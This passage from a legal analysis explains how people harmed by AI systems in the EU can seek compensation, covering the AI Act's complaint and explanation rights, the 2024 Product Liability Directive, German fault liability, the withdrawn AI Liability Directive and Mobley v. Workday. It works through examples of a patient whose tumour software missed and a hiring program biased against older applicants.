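A complaint to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, may lead to an investigation, but the authority cannot award compensation. Complaints about systems that the AI Office supervises go through the office's own form, and those about other systems go through national channels, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A job applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool would therefore need to know whose model the tool runs on to choose the right route, although the office may pass a complaint on.

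The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant can use this right, but a patient whose scan was misread by a medical device normally cannot, because such devices are high-risk under Annex I rather than Annex III.

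The employer must give the explanation but may know little more than the score the program produced, and the article does not oblige the developer to help. An explanation also covers only one decision, so an applicant may learn that the program gave little weight to experience from before 2010, but not that it shortlists older people less often. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU for guidelines that link explanations to enforcement and redress.

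Article 110 lets approved consumer bodies bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. These bodies can seek compensation only where another law provides for it, and a job applicant may not count as a consumer.

### Strict liability for defective software

The main source of compensation for physical harm is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December, which would have left products launched on that day under neither the new directive nor its 1985 predecessor.

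Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 Product Liability Directive covered software. The new directive lists software as a product, and its recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. Only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless people use the property only for work. Destroyed or corrupted data is covered only if people do not use it for work at all. The manufacturer must also pay for losses that result from any of this damage, such as lost earnings. A lost job or a refused loan does not qualify on its own, and recital 24 lists discrimination among the harms that do not trigger liability.

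A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, a court must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to learn after release, the effect of other products used with it, and any recall.

The 1985 directive let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defence while the product is within the manufacturer's control, if the defect results from software or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can supply updates has control, so the rule covers most connected software. A manufacturer whose tumour software was accurate in January but not in September may therefore be liable for failing to update it. The patient does not have to show how often the manufacturer should have checked the software, so strict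 liability makes up for much of what Article 72 leaves undefined.

A manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. The test is objective, so a company that never looked at its data cannot rely on its own ignorance. It could, however, argue that the decline in performance was too small for any available method to detect.

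### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, usually from evidence that the manufacturer holds. Once the claimant has made the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review, adds that a company may have to compile its evidence into an understandable form. For example, a manufacturer with two years of raw error reports might have to turn them into monthly error rates it never calculated for itself.

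The directive also contains several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can rebut.

| What the court presumes | What the claimant must show | Difficulty in an AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defendant may never have collected the data, or may have lawfully deleted the logs |
| Defect | The product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage | The AI Act sets few measurable limits |
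| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | One missed tumour may be an ordinary error |
| Causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | The claimant must establish the defect first |
| Defect, causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The claimant still needs evidence of likelihood |

The AI Act's undefined duties matter most for the presumption based on a breach of safety requirements. A claimant might argue that the manufacturer breached Article 72 by reviewing its data only once a year, but the manufacturer would reply that the article sets no frequency, metric or threshold. Even a proven breach might not trigger the presumption, because the presumption requires that "the product" fail to comply, and Article 72 regulates what the company does after the sale.

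A claimant would do better to rely on Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. "Appropriate" is as vague as anything in Article 72, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the stated figure is 95% of tumours detected and the software detects only 91%, the claimant can cite the difference. However, the provider chooses the figure, and a lower one would have made the breach harder to prove.

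There is a case for leaving the duties open. If the law required tumour software to find at least 90% of tumours, a manufacturer whose software found 91% would cite its compliance as proof of safety, even if competitors' software found 97%. Under an open standard, a court can ask what a careful company would have done with the same data, and can expect more as methods improve. A claimant who cannot prove a breach can still prove the defect directly or rely on the presumption for complex cases.

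This argument works for a patient with a serious injury, whose damages may be enough to pay for an expert. It works less well for smaller claims, because one document can be enough to show a missed deadline, while a dispute about reasonable care usually needs an expert on each side. Lawmakers could also set minimum requirements without making compliance a complete defence. The directive already allows for this, since a product that breaches safety rules is presumed defective, but compliance excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

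### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Portugal.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. Five days before the deadline, its government had still not put a bill before parliament, though consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November (Januschewsky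 (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The delay affects injured people because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. An Austrian patient could ask a court to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state for its delay. Both routes are slower and less certain than a claim under an Austrian law implementing the directive.

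National laws may also differ where the directive was meant to make them uniform. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", so claimants there could obtain the presumption for complex cases more easily. The directive does not expressly allow this weaker wording, and courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. The directive does let countries choose whether to keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland excludes it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

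### A patient whose tumour the software missed

Suppose a company sells its tumour-detection software to a German hospital in January 2029. The software misses five tumours in every hundred, the rate stated in its instructions. The hospital then installs new scanners, and the unchanged software starts to miss nine in every hundred. In September it misses a woman's tumour, and the radiologist relies on the result. Another hospital finds the tumour a year later, after it has spread.

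The directive clearly covers her injury. To prove the defect, her lawyers would ask for the company's figures on missed tumours since the scanners changed. Medical device law helps her because it requires the company to set threshold values in its surveillance plan. If the plan required action at 6%, she can show that the software exceeded the company's own limit. The company might have had no such limit if only the AI Act had applied.

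The company cannot defend itself by showing that the software was sound when released if it could have supplied an update for the new scanners. It would have a stronger defence if its instructions excluded those scanners and the hospital ignored the instructions, although the directive also takes foreseeable use into account.

Causation is harder for the patient to prove. Of the nine tumours that the software now misses, it would have missed five anyway, so the chance that the decline caused this miss is four in nine, or 44%. On these figures alone, she could not show that the decline was probably to blame. The directive helps by presuming the link, since a missed tumour is typical of software that has become worse at finding tumours. The company would then use the same figures to try to rebut the presumption. Running a corrected version of the software on her stored scan would provide better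 evidence. If it finds the tumour, the decline probably caused the miss. She would still have to address the medical question of how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

The radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient, because the directive rules out such a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage. The company can seek a share of the compensation from the hospital under national law. The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

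If the software had still been missing only five tumours in a hundred, she might have received no compensation. Software that performs as promised is probably not defective, and a radiologist who sensibly relied on it was probably not negligent. In a 2023 article on the EU's two draft liability directives, Mindy Duffourc and Sara Gerke warned that patients might be unable to get compensation for some injuries from opaque medical AI under either strict or fault-based liability.

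### Claims based on fault

National laws also allow claims against a company that caused harm through carelessness. These claims can cover losses that the Product Liability Directive does not, but the claimant has to show what the company should have done, so the undefined duties matter more than they do under the Directive.

One way to seek compensation is to point to a breach of statutory duty. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, someone who culpably breaches a law intended to protect others must pay for the resulting damage, including purely financial loss. Courts have not settled whether the AI Act is such a law, but a 2023 ruling on diesel cars suggests that it could be. The EU's Court of Justice decided that the EU's vehicle approval rules also protect individual buyers, who must be able to claim compensation if their car contains illegal emissions software. Germany's Federal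 Court of Justice, which had previously refused such claims for mere negligence, then allowed buyers to recover between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

The AI Act also aims to protect individuals, since its stated purposes include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But the vehicle rules banned a specific device, and an expert could determine whether a car had one. A claimant relying on Article 72 would first have to persuade the court that the article required, say, monthly checks. The claimant would have a much easier case against a provider that never wrote a monitoring plan.

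German courts have also developed a duty to monitor products after sale that does not depend on any AI statute. The leading cases, from 1981, concerned apple growers whose fungicide had stopped working because the fungus had become resistant. The Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must follow how its product performs in use and warn of dangers that emerge. The manufacturer can be liable if growers rely on an ineffective spray and therefore don't use one that works. The parallel with AI is close because the fungicide, like the tumour software in the example, had not itself changed.

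In 1986, the court held that a manufacturer may also have to watch for dangers from other companies' accessories. The case concerned a motorcyclist who had died on a Honda fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. Article 72 contains a similar duty for AI, to analyse interactions with other systems, but it applies only "where relevant", a phrase that is not explained.

The German duty is no more precise than Article 72 about how often a company must check, but it is easier to apply because courts have spent more than forty years deciding what manufacturers should have noticed and when. Manufacturers must look for information, for instance in scientific literature and accident reports, as well as deal with complaints. However, the claimant generally has to prove that the manufacturer neglected the duty. In a 2008 case about nursing beds, a German court also held that a manufacturer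 that discovers a danger need not always pay for repairs, because a warning may be enough.

### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such fault-based claims easier. It would not have created a new right to compensation. Instead, it would have changed what claimants had to prove under national law, in two main ways:

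- A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage, even before the injured person sued. If the company refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care.
- If the claimant proved a relevant breach, and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that output.

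The proposal covered any damage for which national law allowed a claim, and the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. It would therefore have helped people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But the claimant would have had to prove a breach of a listed duty. The list covered data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action, but not post-market monitoring. A job applicant would still have had to show that the program was not "appropriately" accurate or that the developer had been too slow to correct a known fault.

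In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Critics of the proposal thought the new Product Liability Directive made it unnecessary. Their argument is reasonable for physical injuries, but the Product Liability Directive does not help an applicant who has lost out on a job.

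### Mobley v. Workday

The closest real test of a developer's liability for biased hiring software is a US lawsuit against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company, not the employers who used its software, in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

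In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Workday's argument that anti-discrimination law did not apply to a software vendor. American law also binds an employer's "agent", and the court held that a vendor can be one if employers delegate to it a traditional task such as rejecting candidates. Judge Rita Lin gave the example of a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be discriminating intentionally, because they would not know about the screening, so nobody would be liable if the vendor were not.

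The court contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet is not involved in deciding whom to hire. The court allowed the claims based on the tools' unequal effects to proceed, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate.

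In May 2025, the court allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join the age discrimination claim, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California law to proceed, including for applicants outside the state. The same ruling allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to screen out people with disabilities (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

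The applicants have had less success obtaining evidence. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday stores the data on its own servers, but in separate accounts that its contracts forbid it to access freely. The court also held that Workday's bias tests of one feature were privileged, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

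On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse a broader class action and to break up the group that had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the available data did not include it. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

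If that comparison is accurate, it is a serious problem for the applicants. But it relies on what the plaintiffs remember of their own applications, and the two groups of employers may have offered different jobs. The lack of age data weakens both sides' cases, because nobody can show whether the tools treated older people fairly. The court has not decided whether any of the tools discriminate, and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

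The case shows that access to data depends heavily on who holds it. A European developer could use the same kind of contract to keep its customers' figures out of reach of both its own monitoring and a later claimant. Its bias tests might be harder to protect because, as Reed Smith points out, many EU countries do not treat advice from a company's own lawyers as privileged.

### An applicant whom the program marked down

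Suppose the 56-year-old whom an employer rejected in March 2028 applied in Germany. An update to the CV-ranking program has lowered the share of older applicants it shortlists from 20% to 16%. An equality body reveals the bias in autumn 2029.

A job applicant rejected by hiring software cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because she has lost the chance of a job but suffered no injury. If the rejection had caused medically recognised depression, the directive would cover that type of damage. She would still have to persuade a court that the "safety" people may expect from hiring software includes protection against depression, which seems unlikely.

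Her best claim is against the employer under German equal treatment law. If the employer would have rejected her anyway, compensation for the discrimination itself cannot exceed three months' salary, or €10,500 for a job that pays €3,500 a month. She normally has two months to claim from when she learns the facts that suggest discrimination, so discovering them late does not necessarily rule out her claim.

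The drop from 20% to 16% could be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, but it is weak evidence that the update affected her own application. Of every hundred older applicants, the program now rejects 84, and it would have rejected 80 of those before the update. The chance that she was rejected because of the update is therefore four in 84, or about 5%. Without the old version of the program and her CV, she cannot show that she was one of the four, and even if she had been shortlisted, she might not have got the job. She will find it very hard to recover lost earnings, which are worth far more than €10,500.

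In a 2012 case, an applicant named Galina Meister wanted to know whom a German company had hired instead of her. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to provide any as evidence of discrimination. Article 86 will help such applicants a little, because the employer will have to explain the program's role.

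A claim against the developer is much less promising. The German equal treatment law directs such claims at the employer, and it has no rule that treats a vendor as the employer's agent in the way the California court did. She could allege a breach of the AI Act, but that claim depends on whether the Act counts as a protective law, which is uncertain. She could also allege a breach of data protection law, which allows claims for both financial and emotional harm, but she would have to identify a rule that the developer broke. The developer could therefore cause the bias without paying her anything. The employer could try to recover its costs from the developer under their contract, but the developer's standard terms may limit what it owes.

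### When the provider and the deployer blame each other

In both examples, each company can plausibly blame the other. The provider can say that the hospital or employer ignored the instructions, and the deployer can say that it could not see a fault inside the software. Suppose the evidence gives a 45% chance that only the provider was at fault, a 45% chance that only the deployer was, and a 10% chance that neither was. There is a 90% chance that one of the companies was at fault, but an injured person who must prove fault against a particular company loses against both.

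In a 2019 report on liability for AI and other digital technologies, expert advisers to the Commission considered cases where several companies cooperate to provide parts of one technological unit. They recommended making all the companies liable for the whole sum if the victim can show that one of the parts caused the damage but not which one. The companies would then divide the cost between themselves. The advisers also proposed strict liability for operators of certain dangerous technologies, and in 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

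The German legal scholar Gerhard Wagner argues that manufacturers should bear more of the liability. People who use an autonomous system have little influence over its behaviour, while the manufacturer can redesign it, so the manufacturer is usually better placed to prevent harm. But hospitals decide which patients the software is used on, and employers decide how much weight to give a score. If only the manufacturer paid, hospitals and employers would have less reason to train their staff or respond to warnings. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, which she calls a "moral crumple zone", where people blame the human closest to an automated system, such as a radiologist, for failures that person could barely control.

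The European Parliament and Council adopted part of the advisers' solution. Under the Product Liability Directive, each company liable for the same damage can have to pay for all of it. If a software firm builds a diagnostic tool on a defective model that it rents, a patient harmed by the tool can therefore sue either the firm or the model company. The firm can then recover money from the model company, unless the model company is a small enterprise and the firm has waived that right in their contract. This shared liability does not extend to a hospital that only uses the tool, or to an employer. It applies only once the claimant has established a defect, so a patient can still lose if the court finds that the software was adequate and the hospital relied on it reasonably.

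Joint liability for providers and deployers would work well for the patient, because she was clearly injured and the two companies know far more than she does about what went wrong. It would make a deployer with money, such as a large hospital, pay first for a small developer's mistakes, but a hospital, unlike a patient, can require its suppliers to carry insurance. Joint liability would change little for the applicant unless lawmakers also gave her a claim against the developer, since only the employer clearly owes her anything at present.
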